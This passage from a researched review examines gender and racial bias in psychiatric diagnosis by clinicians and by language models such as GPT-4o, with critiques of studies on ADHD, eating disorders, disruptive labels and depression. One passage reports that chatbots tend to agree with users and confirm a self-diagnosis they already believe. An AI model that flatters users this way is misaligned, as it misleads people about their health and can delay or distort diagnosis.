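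The researchers also set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to 0.1. At this temperature, a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, even if another is almost as likely. The setting raises the probability of each option to the tenth power and then rescales the results to add up to one.

A low temperature setting can make a slight leaning in a model look like a near-certain rule. Suppose a model choosing between depression and anorexia gives depression a probability of 55% for a Black patient and 45% for a White patient. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, it would diagnose depression 10 percentage points more often in Black patients. At 0.1, it would diagnose depression in about 88% of Black patients and 12% of White patients, a difference of 76 points.

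McCalla and colleagues accept that a forced choice may exaggerate the differences, but argue that it is unlikely to change their direction. They also point out that some intake forms and triage tools require a single category. Someone chatting with a model about their eating would more often get a list of possibilities, and the model could mention both anorexia and depression to everyone and change only the order. The study cannot show how much of the bias would remain in such a conversation.

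Random variation is a less serious worry. The researchers did not measure how much the diagnoses vary between identical runs. As the closest substitute, they reran 192 vignettes on eight of the configurations, at temperatures of 0 and 0.1, and 97.5% of the diagnoses matched. Half of those vignettes were clear cases. Even if every mismatch came from the ambiguous half, only about 5% of the diagnoses in that half would have changed, far too few to explain the gaps between groups.

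The study is limited evidence about current systems because all the models it tested were well behind the best available by December 2026. They ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025. The researchers left out GPT-5, which was already available, because they had built their software for older models. They could not test Google's Gemini because of access problems.

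Newer models are not necessarily less biased. In the study, Mistral's more capable model had the largest odds ratio for depression in Black patients, at 11.72, and Meta's cheaper one had the smallest, at 2.69. The two Mistral models agreed on ambiguous cases barely more often than by chance, so results from one version of a model don't reliably predict results from the next.

### Severity and quality of life

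A model can also rate men and women differently when the diagnosis is already known. Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, tested this with 30 published case descriptions, 22 of anorexia and 8 of bulimia. They wrote four versions of each, varying the gender of the patient and of the partner the patient lived with. GPT-4, in the role of a clinical psychologist, then filled in two questionnaires about each patient three times.

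On a questionnaire that measures eating disorder severity from 0 to 6, GPT-4 gave men an average score of 5.65 and women 5.61. Neither gender nor sexual orientation made a significant difference. This is weak evidence of fairness, because scores so close to the maximum leave little room for one group to score higher. The scores were also about 1.6 points higher than those of real patients.

The other questionnaire measured quality of life related to mental health on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Men averaged 12.8 and women 15.1. Schnepper and colleagues call this a bias because they know of no evidence that men with eating disorders have a worse quality of life than equally ill women. They suggest that GPT-4's scores may reflect the idea that men rarely have mental health problems, so a man who does must be badly affected.

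The evidence for this finding is weak. The gap of 2.3 points is slightly smaller than the 3 to 9 points that researchers usually consider meaningful to patients, and the p-value was 0.04. Schnepper and colleagues tested the effects of gender, sexual orientation and their combination on each of the two questionnaires, which makes six tests. If the tests were independent and no real effects existed, there would still be about a one in four chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

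The significant estimate is also specific to heterosexual patients, because of how the researchers coded their statistical model. Among them, men scored 3.2 points lower than women. The gap among gay patients was 1.2 points, but the data do not establish that the two gaps differ. GPT-4's scores for both sexes were about 20 points below those of real patients, a much larger error than the difference between men and women.

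This bias, if it is real, differs from that of clinicians, who may overlook eating disorders in men. GPT-4's answers instead treated men with eating disorders as slightly worse off. But many of the case descriptions named the diagnosis, so the experiment could not show whether GPT-4 would have recognised the illness without it.

Of the 30 original cases, 28 described women. To create male versions, Schnepper and colleagues changed the patient's sex and removed details such as menstruation and heights implausibly low for a man. The clear vignettes in McCalla's study also described the familiar symptoms of calorie counting and fear of weight gain. Both studies tested whether models judge men fairly when the men have symptoms typical of women, and they show little about whether a model would recognise an eating disorder in a man who trains obsessively and follows a strict diet to build muscle.

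## ADHD in women who ask a chatbot about their symptoms

People expect a patient with ADHD to be a boy. The disorder involves lasting inattention, such as losing things and leaving tasks unfinished, or hyperactivity and impulsivity, such as fidgeting and interrupting. The DSM-5 distinguishes an inattentive, a hyperactive-impulsive and a combined type. A woman whose inattention nobody noticed at school can now ask a chatbot about it.

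### Who receives the diagnosis

In English general practice records from 2025, 1.48% of males and 0.91% of females had a recorded ADHD diagnosis, a male-to-female ratio of about 1.6 to one, according to *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder in Children and Adults in England, 2000–2025*. The ratio was about 2.5 to one among under-18s, but slightly more women than men had the diagnosis between the ages of 35 and 54. Salehpour and Gonzalez-Lima put the adult ratio at roughly two to one, though close to equal in many population samples.

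Late diagnosis in women is a better explanation than boys outgrowing ADHD more often, because the same review reports that males and females are equally likely to recover by adulthood. In a Swedish register study, the average age at diagnosis was 23.5 for females and 19.6 for males, according to Simply Psychology's *Time After Time*. Part of that delay may reflect a real difference in timing, because girls' symptoms often increase in early adolescence, when boys' symptoms have been obvious for years. The DSM-5 requires some symptoms before age 12, which makes ADHD hard to diagnose when symptoms appear later.

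### Different symptoms or different recognition

Some researchers think that clinicians miss ADHD in women because it looks different than in men. *Bias by gender* (Platania, Starreveld and colleagues, 2025) compared symptoms in 2,257 adults, 61% of them women, whom Dutch clinics had diagnosed with ADHD using a semi-structured interview. Men and women described very similar symptoms, and about 97% of each had difficulty sustaining attention. The largest differences were small and mostly in hyperactivity, which women reported more often: 88% of women and 79% of men felt restless, and 63% of women and 52% of men talked excessively. However, men more often remembered disruptive behaviour in childhood, such as leaving their seat in class.

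Platania and colleagues infer that women's late diagnosis may have less to do with their symptoms than with stereotypes and other social causes. But everyone in the sample already had a diagnosis, which weakens this argument. The sample excludes women whose ADHD looks unusual enough for clinicians to miss it, and the researchers themselves expect larger sex differences among undiagnosed people.

Other evidence suggests that girls and women need more visible symptoms than boys and men to be diagnosed. Solberg, Posserud and colleagues, in *Sex differences in self‐reported attention‐deficit/hyperactivity disorder symptoms in clinical and population‐based cohorts*, found a larger difference between people with and without ADHD among females than among males. Yet in the Dutch sample, clinicians rated men's and women's ADHD about equally severe.

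The ratio of boys to girls with ADHD also depends on who rates the symptoms. Salehpour and Gonzalez-Lima report that boys outnumber girls by 2.5 to one when researchers rely on parents alone and by 5.3 to one when parents and teachers must agree. Clinicians often ask both, because the DSM-5 requires symptoms in more than one setting. Teachers may overlook quiet girls, or some girls may control their symptoms at school and struggle at home.

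Evidence that unequal referral explains the gender gap in ADHD diagnosis is limited, though the explanation is popular. *Individual child factors affecting the diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)*, a systematic review, found that boys were more likely to be diagnosed, or were diagnosed earlier, with two exceptions. But studies of individual steps toward diagnosis found no effect of the child's gender on whether parents noticed a problem or contacted a service. Only a few studies examined each step, and small effects at several steps could still add up.

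Beheshti, Chavanon and colleagues repeated a German vignette experiment with 344 Iranian psychiatrists to isolate the clinician's effect on diagnosis (*ADHD overdiagnosis and the role of patient gender among Iranian psychiatrists*, 2021). Each psychiatrist read one of four cases, about either a boy called Ali or a girl called Sara. One case met every criterion for ADHD, two fell short, and one described an anxiety disorder with similar symptoms.

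The psychiatrists wrongly diagnosed ADHD in 29% of the boys and 21% of the girls who did not meet the criteria. They correctly diagnosed it in 58% of the boys and 74% of the girls who had it. If they were biased, it was toward overdiagnosing boys rather than missing girls.

Even the bias toward diagnosing ADHD in boys is uncertain. Beheshti and colleagues report that the odds of an ADHD diagnosis were 2.45 times as high for boys, but that figure comes from a statistical model with many adjustments. In the raw counts, psychiatrists diagnosed ADHD in 62 of 173 boys and 60 of 171 girls. Beheshti and colleagues also report a significant gap between boys and girls in wrong diagnoses, but a standard test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.12. The case that met the criteria for ADHD described the combined type, so the experiment could not show whether psychiatrists miss ADHD in girls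 who are mainly inattentive.

On balance, the human evidence favours late recognition over a distinctly female form of ADHD, but it does not establish where recognition fails.

### Describing oneself to a chatbot

A clinician's vignette usually includes the information a model needs for a diagnosis, such as when the symptoms began, where they occur and which symptoms the patient denies. Someone typing into a chatbot mentions only a few complaints. A DSM-5 diagnosis of ADHD in an adult requires at least five symptoms of inattention or five of hyperactivity and impulsivity. Few people would list them all or think to mention what they were like at age 11, so the model has to ask for the missing information or guess.

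Men and women may also differ in how they describe their symptoms in their own words. In the Dutch interviews, men more often recognised themselves in examples of failure, such as missing deadlines, and women in ways of coping. About 30% of the women and 20% of the men said they kept rigid lists to avoid forgetting things. A chatbot could easily mistake a woman's account of her lists and schedules for anxiety or good organisation. It would then miss ADHD more often in women, even if it gave the same answer to men who wrote the same words. A counterfactual pair would not detect this, as with the word "anxious" in a doctor's note.

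A user may state her gender, hint at it by mentioning a husband, or give no clue. Researchers studying one kind of cue have to remove the others. In *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) took their material from online posts and changed "my husband" to "my partner".

Language models also tend to agree with the user. Someone who asks whether she has ADHD may be told that it sounds likely, while someone with the same symptoms who asks why she is so anxious may get an answer about anxiety. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan warn that people can mistake a chatbot's repetition of their own belief for outside confirmation. If women are slower to suspect ADHD in themselves, an agreeable chatbot will prolong the delay. It could also lead to overdiagnosis, since Salehpour and Gonzalez-Lima report that females seek help for ADHD more often than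 males do.

### Choosing between women, men and basketball

In October 2026, Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan published a first attempt to measure gender associations in this setting. Their experiment used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many people had used through ChatGPT but was several generations old by then. The prompt gave the model a first-person sentence and told it to pick "Women", "Men" or "Basketball". Basketball is unrelated to the sentences, so a model that often chose it would not be making a meaningful association. GPT-4o chose it or gave no valid answer only 9% to 10% of the time, and the researchers excluded those answers from the gender comparison.

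In a second version, the researchers replaced the two gender words with a man's and a woman's first name. They drew five men's and five women's names from US birth records and used all 25 pairs, such as Shawn and Kristin.

The sentences came mainly from Reddit posts containing the word "undiagnosed". The researchers used GPT-4o to match sentences from the posts to the examples in the diagnostic interview that the Dutch clinics used, which gave them one sentence for each of the 18 DSM-5 symptoms. One was "My stuff is always scattered everywhere, and my house is a clutter." For the combined type, they joined each of five inattentive sentences to each of five hyperactive ones. GPT-4o then rephrased everything ten times.

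Tests of this kind usually treat an even split between men and women as unbiased. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan instead compared GPT-4o's answers with the share of women in Platania's clinical sample, separately for each type of ADHD. The table gives the percentage of women in each case. The figure for hyperactive sentences with names is an estimate from the published totals.

| Type of ADHD | Gender stated | Names only | Clinical sample |
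|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 80.4% | 38.5% | 59.2% |
| Hyperactive-impulsive | 72.3% | about 60% | 72.7% |
| Combined | 93.1% | 60.7% | 61.3% |

When the options were "Women" and "Men", GPT-4o chose women at rates well above their clinical share for two of the three types. When the options were names, it came close to the clinical share only for the combined type. It favoured men for inattentive sentences, although inattention is the form of ADHD that people associate with women. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan describe the answers for the first two types with names as nearly gender-neutral because women made up 49% of them overall, but GPT-4o favoured men in one type and women in the other.

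The significance tests also make the results look more certain than they are. They treat thousands of answers as independent, but those answers are based on only 18 original sentences. A few sentences that sound feminine or masculine for reasons unrelated to ADHD could shift the results in a whole row of the table.

### Whether the model over-corrected

Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that names reveal the model's default associations, while the words "women" and "men" may trigger its training against bias and make it overcorrect. Young and Matthews similarly suspected, in their audit of pain management, that models treat explicit labels with special care.

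The results don't fit well with the explanation that training taught GPT-4o to resist the idea that ADHD is male. If it had, replacing names with gender words should have raised the share of women most for hyperactive sentences, since hyperactivity is the part of ADHD most associated with boys. The increase was smallest for those sentences, at about 12 percentage points, compared with 42 for inattentive and 32 for combined ones. GPT-4o also already favoured women's names for two of the three types, so there was little male stereotype to correct.

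The prompt never mentioned ADHD either. When a model assigns a sentence about a messy house to women or men, its choice may reflect stereotypes about housework rather than ADHD. Three of the five inattentive sentences used for the combined type are about an untidy room or house, so 15 of the 25 combinations mention one. The combined type also had the highest share of women. Training against stereotypes should have made the model less likely to choose women for such sentences. But housework cannot be the whole explanation, because the same sentences produced a much smaller share of women when the options were names.

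The order of the options could account for more of the change. In one version "Women" always came before "Men", and in the other the man's name always came first. A model that tends to pick the first option would choose women more often in the first version and men more often in the second, which matches the direction of the change in all three rows. Order alone would not explain why the change was so small for hyperactive sentences, or why GPT-4o often chose the woman's name when it came second. But the experiment cannot separate over-correction from order, as the researchers acknowledge. Repeating it with the order reversed would take little work and would show how much of the difference remains.

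### Association and diagnosis

Even a well-controlled version of this test would not measure diagnosis. The model only matches a sentence with one of three options, while a woman using a chatbot wants to know what her symptoms mean. A model could choose "women" for every sentence about clutter and still attribute a woman's clutter to stress rather than ADHD. It might even be more likely to do so if it treats an untidy house as an ordinary complaint for a woman. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan caution that their results concern single symptoms and cannot support conclusions about diagnosis.

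No psychologist or psychiatrist checked the sentences, and some are poor descriptions of ADHD. The automatic matching found Reddit sentences for eight of the nine inattentive symptoms but only two of the nine hyperactive ones. The sentence for being constantly "on the go" describes "rushing in a retina fast-paced medical clinic", and the one for difficulty waiting one's turn is about traffic jams. The posters had no diagnosis, so some may have been describing another problem.

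The clinical sample is also an uncertain standard because it reflects who reached Dutch clinics as adults, and Platania and colleagues warn that referral may have shaped it. In the English records, women made up about 38% of people with an ADHD diagnosis, assuming equal numbers of men and women in the population. If that figure were the standard, GPT-4o's answers to inattentive sentences with names would be almost exactly right, and its answers for the combined type, which matched the Dutch clinics, would include far too many women. The Dutch figure for the hyperactive type comes from only 44 patients, 32 of them women, so the true share of women could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

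Among GPT-4o's answers that stated a gender, women made up 80% for inattentive sentences and 93% for combined ones, which is too high by either standard. This is the opposite of the stereotype that ADHD is a male disorder, but it does not show that the model would recognise ADHD more readily in a woman. To test that, researchers would have to give a model complete self-descriptions from men and women whom clinicians had also interviewed, and count how often it suggested ADHD to those who had it.

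## Antisocial and disruptive labels for Black patients

Clinicians may overlook ADHD in Black children as well as in women. In the United States, Black children are less likely than White children to be diagnosed with ADHD and more likely to be diagnosed with a disruptive behaviour disorder, either oppositional defiant disorder or conduct disorder. A child with oppositional defiant disorder is persistently angry, argumentative and defiant. Conduct disorder involves more serious behaviour, such as violence, theft or destroying property. Both overlap with ADHD, since an impulsive child also breaks rules, and the disorders often occur together.

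Savage, Saint-Hilaire and colleagues (2024) point out in *Racial disparities in the diagnosis of disruptive behavior disorders* that a child diagnosed with ADHD will probably receive medication, therapy and accommodations at school. A child with only a disruptive diagnosis is less likely to get this help, and the stigma can affect how the child is treated at school and in court. A doubtful childhood diagnosis may also become evidence for an adult one, because the DSM-5 allows clinicians to diagnose antisocial personality disorder, a long-standing disregard for other people's rights, only in adults who showed signs of conduct disorder before the age of 15.

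### Conduct disorder and ADHD in Black children

*Large-scale analysis reveals racial disparities in the prevalence of ADHD* (Shalaby, Sengupta and Williams, 2024) counted diagnoses in the US health records of about 41 million Black and White people. ADHD appeared in 1.62% of Black patients' records and 2.18% of White patients' (odds ratio 0.74). Disruptive disorders appeared in 0.55% of Black patients' records and 0.34% of White patients' (odds ratio 1.61). For every 100 patients with ADHD, there were about 34 with a disruptive disorder among Black patients and about 16 among White patients.

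Black patients had less than half of White patients' odds of being diagnosed with inattentive ADHD, but slightly higher odds of being diagnosed with the hyperactive type. Their odds of a diagnosis of childhood-onset conduct disorder were 2.28 times those of White patients. Clinicians may notice Black children who are disruptive but miss those who are quietly inattentive. The disparity in disruptive diagnoses was no smaller among females (odds ratio 1.73) than among males (1.59), so it does not depend only on a stereotype of Black boys.

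These rates include adults and are not adjusted for age, income or region. White patients were 23.9 years old on average at their first ADHD diagnosis and Black patients were 15.7, because clinicians diagnosed far more White people between 18 and 40. Some of the ADHD gap therefore comes from adult diagnoses rather than from clinicians choosing between two labels for a child.

Savage and colleagues studied only children, using the records of 700,770 hospital inpatients from 2017 to 2019. Among children with either ADHD or a disruptive disorder but not both, Black children's odds of having the disruptive diagnosis were 1.40 times those of White children, after adjustment for age, gender, insurance and typical neighbourhood income.

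Most of that difference seems to come from missing ADHD diagnoses. Among all inpatients, Black children's odds of a disruptive diagnosis were only 1.05 times those of White children, while their odds of an ADHD diagnosis were 0.80 times as high. The result for Asian children suggests the same. Among children with one diagnosis or the other, Asian children's odds ratio for the disruptive one was 1.88, higher than for Black children, although Asian children do not have a reputation for being disruptive. *Racial Disparities in Diagnosis of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (Shi, Hunter Guevara and colleagues, 2021) followed 238,011 US children and found that Asian, Black and Hispanic children were all less likely than White children to receive an ADHD diagnosis. A group with few ADHD diagnoses will have a high proportion of disruptive ones even if clinicians do not overuse the disruptive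 label.

Neither set of records shows how the children behaved. Savage and colleagues argue that their adjustment for neighbourhood income makes a social explanation unlikely, but a postcode's median income is weak evidence about one child's home. An unstable family life can contribute to conduct disorder, and the records cannot show whether it was more common among the Black children.

Studies that measured symptoms give stronger evidence, though mainly about ADHD. *Individual child factors affecting the diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)* covers ten US studies of race. Most found that White children were more likely to have a diagnosis, and five of them found that Black children were diagnosed less often even with similar symptoms. Two US studies did not fit this pattern, and a Brazilian study found no association with ethnicity. In a national birth cohort described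 in *A Narrative Review of the Association between Prematurity and Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, Black children were 70% less likely than White children to have an ADHD diagnosis before any adjustment, and a gap remained after the researchers accounted for behaviour. Parents and teachers tend to report more ADHD symptoms in Black children, so a failure to notice the behaviour does not fully explain the gap.

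A conduct label might also displace an autism diagnosis, because an autistic child who cannot cope with a change of routine may lash out. *Prior Diagnoses and Age of Diagnosis in Children Later Diagnosed with Autism* examined which diagnoses autistic children had received first. White children were 1.55 times as likely as Black children to have had a conduct diagnosis, although the researchers had expected Black children to have had more. White children were also more likely to have had earlier diagnoses of ADHD and of adjustment disorder, which is distress after a stressful event. Perhaps they saw more clinicians. The study could not include children whose autism nobody recognised, who are the most likely to have kept a wrong label.

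The evidence that clinicians underdiagnose ADHD in Black children is therefore fairly good. The evidence that they overdiagnose conduct disorder is weaker because it rests mostly on racial differences in diagnosis rates, which could partly reflect differences in behaviour or circumstances.

### Men, women and personality disorders

Clinicians also associate the label "antisocial" with men. In 1989, Ford and Widiger gave psychologists case histories of antisocial personality disorder, histrionic personality disorder (constant attention-seeking and exaggerated emotion) or a mixture of the two. Each history described the patient as a man, as a woman or without stating a sex. For the same case, the psychologists leaned towards diagnosing men as antisocial and women as histrionic.

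Ford and Widiger asked other psychologists to judge whether specific behaviours from the cases met individual diagnostic criteria, and the patient's sex did not affect those ratings. The bias apparently entered when psychologists combined the symptoms into a diagnosis. The clinicians in Gordon's experiment with Mary also rated the symptoms equally but drew different conclusions from them.

A later experiment suggests that a patient's sex biases diagnosis less when the case is clear. Braamhorst and colleagues (2015) tested 180 psychologists in training on borderline and narcissistic personality disorder. Clinicians associate borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships, with women, and narcissistic personality disorder with men. The patient's sex influenced the diagnosis when a case had some features of both disorders but too few to diagnose either.

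Some tests have found similar gender biases in language models. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan cite a 2024 experiment by Chansiri and colleagues that found gendered associations in a model's classification of personality disorders. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) mentions gender bias in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on borderline and narcissistic disorders. A Black man fits both the racial and the male stereotype of an antisocial patient, which is a reason for tests to vary race and sex together.

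### An audit with 39 identities

Pendse, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Gender, Racial, and Ethnic Biases in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including some built for medicine, on 97 cases designed for training clinicians in the DSM-5. They changed names, pronouns and descriptions to suggest 39 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity, while keeping the symptoms constant. If they used all 39 versions of every case, each model assessed 3,783 cases. The cases come with reference diagnoses, so the researchers could measure each model's errors as well as the differences between groups.

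GPT-4o, the model in Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan's ADHD experiment, was the most accurate of the six, and Pendse and colleagues analysed its answers in more depth. It named at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases and added a diagnosis that was not in the reference answer in 70.3%. It therefore did both in at least 53.1% of cases.

PsyPost's *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* reports similar additions in a separate test of three OpenAI models, again including GPT-4o, on 93 cases from a casebook for the DSM's latest revision. The models overdiagnosed when they had no structured guidance.

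In the audit by Pendse and colleagues, GPT-4o diagnosed antisocial behaviour and cultural bereavement only in patients of colour, and it used terms such as "disruptive" more often for Black men. Its accuracy did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity, but it was more accurate for female patients and less accurate for non-binary ones.

### How equal accuracy can hide unequal labels

An answer counted as accurate if it contained one correct diagnosis, even if it also contained wrong ones. Suppose a model assesses 100 Black and 100 White patients who have ADHD and no other disorder. It identifies ADHD in 83 patients from each group, but also diagnoses conduct disorder in 30 of the Black patients and 10 of the White ones. Its accuracy is 83% for both groups, although it has wrongly given a stigmatising diagnosis to three times as many Black patients as White ones. To detect this disparity,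 researchers have to count each kind of added diagnosis separately for each group.

Accuracy might also have been equal because GPT-4o had already seen the cases. Teaching cases like these often circulate with their answers, so some may have been in its training data. It could then have repeated the published diagnosis regardless of the patient's identity. The published answers would have had less influence on additional diagnoses, so the patient's identity could have affected those more. If so, GPT-4o could be less consistent when diagnosing real patients, whose cases it has never seen.

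*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) also found that race affected models' treatment recommendations more than their diagnoses. The study tested four models on ten cases in which the patient's race was omitted, implied or stated as African American.

### How strong the evidence for antisocial labels is

A finding that a diagnosis appeared "only" in patients of colour can be weaker than it sounds. Its strength depends largely on how often GPT-4o made the diagnosis and how many of the 39 identities were White. The design might have combined 13 racial and ethnic groups, one of them White, with three genders. In that case, if GPT-4o had made a diagnosis five times at random, there would have been about a 67% chance that none of the patients were White. It would have had to make the diagnosis 38 times for that chance to fall below 5%. If half the identities were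 White, five times would have been enough.

Even that calculation treats each answer as independent, although a single case could have led to the same unusual diagnosis for many identities. Researchers could check this by reporting both the number of answers that gave the diagnosis and how many of the 97 cases those answers came from.

The DSM-5 does not list antisocial behaviour or cultural bereavement as a mental disorder. It includes antisocial behaviour among problems that may need a clinician's attention, separately from antisocial personality disorder. Cultural bereavement is the grief of people uprooted from their homeland and way of life, and it has no obvious connection with the disruptive stereotype of Black patients. GPT-4o may have guessed from a name that the patient was a migrant, which would be a different kind of stereotyping.

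Of the three results, only the one about "disruptive" concerns Black men specifically, and the word is ambiguous. It can describe a patient's manner, but it also appears in official terms such as "disruptive mood dysregulation disorder", a childhood condition with severe temper outbursts. GPT-4o could have used the word more often for Black men because it described their behaviour more harshly or because it suggested such diagnoses more often. Either would be a bias if the difference exceeded the model's noise floor, but they would need different corrections.

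Subject to these doubts, GPT-4o erred in the same direction as clinicians, though not in quite the same way. The clearest problem in the human studies is missed ADHD diagnoses, while GPT-4o added unsupported labels to answers that were often otherwise correct. A more direct comparison would give clinicians and models vignettes of a child who is inattentive, restless and sometimes defiant, with Black and White versions that are otherwise identical. Researchers could then count how often each version led to a diagnosis of ADHD alone, a disruptive disorder alone, or both.

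Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan note that the audit found models making diagnoses that the DSM-5 had dropped, including paranoid schizophrenia, which psychiatrists in Loring and Powell's experiment chose more often for Black patients. A model that still uses this category has learned from older psychiatric writing. It may have learned older assumptions about patients from the same texts, which could help explain the antisocial and disruptive labels.

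### From a label to a prediction of violence

A word like "disruptive" can do harm even if the diagnosis is right. Savage and colleagues observe that patients can now read their own clinical notes, so an unfair description may make them lose trust in the clinician. Other professionals also read the notes and may expect trouble from a patient they haven't met.

Such expectations matter most in acute psychiatric care, where staff routinely assess how likely patients are to become violent. Dharma and colleagues examined these assessments in 12,650 stays by 7,424 patients at a large Canadian psychiatric hospital between 2016 and 2022. According to Psychiatric News (2024), staff were more likely to consider patients high-risk if the patients had a severe mental illness or had arrived with the police.

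Some of those patients may really have been more dangerous, so Dharma and colleagues also looked at recorded violent incidents, which let them identify patients whom staff had rated as high-risk but who had not been violent. Because Black Americans with early psychosis often arrive with the police, a clinician or a program that treated a police escort as a warning sign could rate Black patients as more dangerous without considering their race.

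Researchers at Toronto's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health reported in 2026 that a risk model flagged already disadvantaged groups. A risk model predicts future events, so researchers can check its warnings against what patients later do, which is harder with a psychiatric diagnosis. For violence, however, the warning can affect the later record. Staff may watch a flagged patient more closely, intervene sooner and record an outburst they would have overlooked in someone else. If developers then trained the next model on those records, it would learn that the warning had been correct.

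## Depression across race, sex and income

Governments regularly survey the public for symptoms of depression, including people who have never seen a doctor about them. Researchers can therefore compare who reports symptoms with who gets diagnosed. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) covers the main US health survey for 2021 to 2023, in which symptom scores suggested depression in 16.0% of females and 10.1% of males aged 12 or over. The rate was 22.1% among people below the poverty line and 7.4% in the highest income group. If these scores are roughly right, even accurate diagnosis would produce unequal rates by sex and income.

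The survey used the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that asks how often nine symptoms have bothered someone in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The PHQ-8 leaves out the ninth question, about thoughts of death or self-harm, so its total runs from 0 to 24. On either version, a total of 10 is the usual threshold for probable depression, at which a clinician would consider treatment.

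### Women's diagnoses and men's missed depression

Several studies suggest that doctors diagnose depression more readily in women than in men with similar symptoms. Bacigalupe, Martín and colleagues (2024), in *Is the diagnosis and treatment of depression gender-biased?*, studied 2,941 people aged 60 or over in Stockholm. Doctors interviewed them about their symptoms, and researchers who did not know their sex then applied the DSM criteria, finding depression in 5.1% of women and 5.0% of men. But 9.7% of the women and 6.1% of the men had a depression diagnosis in the national register of hospital and specialist care. Women were still 44% more likely to have one after adjustment for age, symptom severity and use of health services.

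The comparison has two weaknesses. The interviewing doctors knew each patient's sex, which could have influenced the symptoms they recorded. The register also went back five years, while the interview measured current depression, so a woman who had recovered would look like a case of overdiagnosis. The gap between women and men was clear among former non-manual workers, but there was no sign of it among former manual workers. Earlier research had suggested that disadvantaged women were the most likely to be overdiagnosed.

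Men with depression may also go untreated. Among the people in Stockholm whom the researchers judged to be depressed, 34.4% of women and 16.3% of men were taking antidepressants. *Gender differences in positive screen for depression and diagnosis among older adults* found that, among older adults in Chile whose PHQ-9 scores suggested depression, 34% of women and 19% of men had been diagnosed. More educated men were more likely to have been diagnosed.

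*Detection and management of depression in adult primary care patients* reports that doctors in Hong Kong who had not seen their patients' PHQ-9 scores also diagnosed depression more often in women. But they recognised it in only 23% of all the patients who scored above the threshold. When doctors miss most cases, a higher rate of diagnosis in women can arise because they miss depression less often in women, or because they wrongly diagnose it more often.

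Depression may be harder to recognise in men because some show it as anger, heavy drinking or risk-taking. The DSM criteria for depression do not include these behaviours, and *New directions in male-tailored psychotherapy for depression* argues that standard questionnaires therefore miss many depressed men.

*The Experience of Symptoms of Depression in Men vs Women* tested this idea with data from a US survey of 5,692 people. On a scale that included such behaviours, 26.3% of men and 21.9% of women met the researchers' criteria for depression. On a second scale, which combined these behaviours with the traditional symptoms, 30.6% of men and 33.3% of women met the criteria, but the difference was not significant.

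The result depends on which symptoms count as depression. The investigators developed both scales, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Adding symptoms that are more common in men will raise men's rate whether or not depression causes those symptoms. Nearly a third of the sample met the criteria on the combined scale, and many of them may have been angry or drunk heavily without being depressed.

### Fewer diagnoses for Black patients

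US surveys disagree about whether depression is more common in Black or White people. *Prevalence and distribution of major depressive disorder* describes a large survey that used structured interviews with national samples. HealthDay's *Depression Hits U.S. Blacks Harder Than Whites* (2007) reports that 10.4% of African Americans, 12.9% of Caribbean Black people and 17.9% of White people had ever had depression. The rates for the past year were much closer, at 5.9%, 7.2% and 6.9%. More than half of the African Americans who had ever been depressed had been depressed in the past year, compared with about 39% of the White people. Depression seems to be less common among African Americans but to last longer or return more often.

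Questionnaires tend to give a different picture. *Depressive Symptoms among Economically Disadvantaged African American Older Adults* cites figures from the main US health survey that put depression at 9.2% in Black people, 8.2% in Hispanic people, 7.9% in White people and 3.1% in Asian people. Black Americans generally have lower rates of diagnosable disorder but similar or higher levels of distress, according to *Are Distressed Black Women Also Depressed?*

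Income and health explain some of the disagreement. *Do assets explain the relation between race/ethnicity and probable depression* cites a study of people aged 54 to 65 in which major depression was more common in Black people than in White people, but less common after adjustment for social, economic and health differences.

Diagnosis rates in ordinary care show a larger gap. *Using the Electronic Medical Record to Examine Racial and Ethnic Differences* found that 7.6% of African American and 11.4% of White patients had a depression diagnosis in a sample of 85,790 US primary care patients, though these records do not show who had symptoms.

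Hall, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders*, avoided this problem by linking a survey of new mothers in Michigan to their insurance claims. All 1,216 women in the analysis had reported symptoms of depression and had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Clinicians had diagnosed a mood or anxiety disorder in 44.5% of the White women and 27.2% of the Black women. The gap did not shrink between 2016 and 2020, although most obstetricians were by then screening their patients for depression.

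Hall's study does not isolate clinicians' judgement, because Black women may have had fewer appointments or been less willing to disclose symptoms. Hall and colleagues also cite a study of seven US areas that found no racial difference in women's own reports of whether they had been diagnosed. But *Racial Inequality in the Prevalence of Symptom-Based Depression Versus Self-Reported Medical Diagnosis* found a pattern like Michigan's in Brazil's 2019 national health survey. Black and White people had similar rates of depressive symptoms after adjustment, but Black people's odds of having a diagnosis were 0.77 times those of White people.

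There is therefore reasonable evidence that depression is under-recognized in Black patients, including the missed depression among Black patients diagnosed with schizophrenia in New Jersey. It is unclear how much of this is due to diagnostic bias and how much to unequal access to care.

### Simulated people from 120 groups

In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, the experiment with 120 simulated group identities mentioned earlier, independent researcher Patrick Keough gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 questionnaires that included the PHQ-8. The groups covered every combination of five racial categories, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses. Keough described each group in two ways, as a clinician's intake form and in the first person, and ran each description 30 times per model, which gave 28,800 responses. He prompted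 the models to give answers that were statistically likely for that group in the US population.

Keough compared the answers with the main US health survey from 2005 to 2018. The survey had no question about gender identity, so the comparison excluded simulated transgender people. The table shows average PHQ-8 scores. The simulated averages are the survey averages plus Keough's published errors.

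| Group | Survey | Simulated | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
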